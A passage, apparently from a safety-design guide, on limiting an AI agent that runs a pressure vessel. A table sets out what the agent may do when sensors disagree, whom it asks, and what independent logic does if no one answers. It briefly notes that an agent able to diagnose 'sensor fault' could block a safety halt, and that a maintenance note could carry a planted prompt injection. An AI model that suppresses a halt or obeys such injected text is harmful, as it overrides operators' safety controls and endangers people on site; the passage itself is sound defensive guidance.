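The agent does not decide which safety reading to ignore. Designers can easily give it that power by accident. Under NVIDIA's leak policies, for example, a diagnosis of "sensor fault" keeps the power on, so an agent that can make this diagnosis can prevent a halt. Text such as a maintenance note can also mislead the agent, because it might be out of date or an attacker might have planted an instruction in it (prompt injection). The agent can show the note to the operator, who can phone the technician.

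The defaults in the last column must run in the ordinary controls or the protective logic, because a crashed agent cannot carry them out. The deadlines are set for a slow rise in pressure, as in the timed halt described earlier. The separate pressure switch at 14 bar works whatever the agent does.

| Conflict | What the agent may do | Whom it asks | If no one answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B differ by more than 0.5 bar, both below 12 bar | Keep the current settings or lower them | Operator, who calls a technician | No increase in feed or pressure until the repair |
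| One reads 12 bar or more, the other less | Cut the feed by half | Operator, within 15 minutes | The protective logic halts the vessel |
| Both read 12 bar or more, or either reads 14 | Nothing | Nobody, but the operator gets a message | The vessel has already halted |
| More flows in than out, but the level does not rise | Cut the feed by half | Operator, who sends someone to look for a leak, within 10 minutes | The protective logic halts the vessel |
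| A valve signals "open" but nothing flows through it | Undo any unfinished change that raised the feed or pressure | Operator, within 10 minutes | The ordinary controller runs the vessel at reduced feed |
| A note blames a sensor that still has a vote | Show the note to the operator | Operator | The sensor keeps its vote |
| The checks reject three proposals in a row, or the agent's data are more than 10 seconds old | Nothing | Operator | The ordinary controller runs the vessel, and any earlier cut in feed stays |
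| Two people give opposite instructions | Follow the one that lowers the feed or pressure | Shift supervisor | The safer instruction stays in force |
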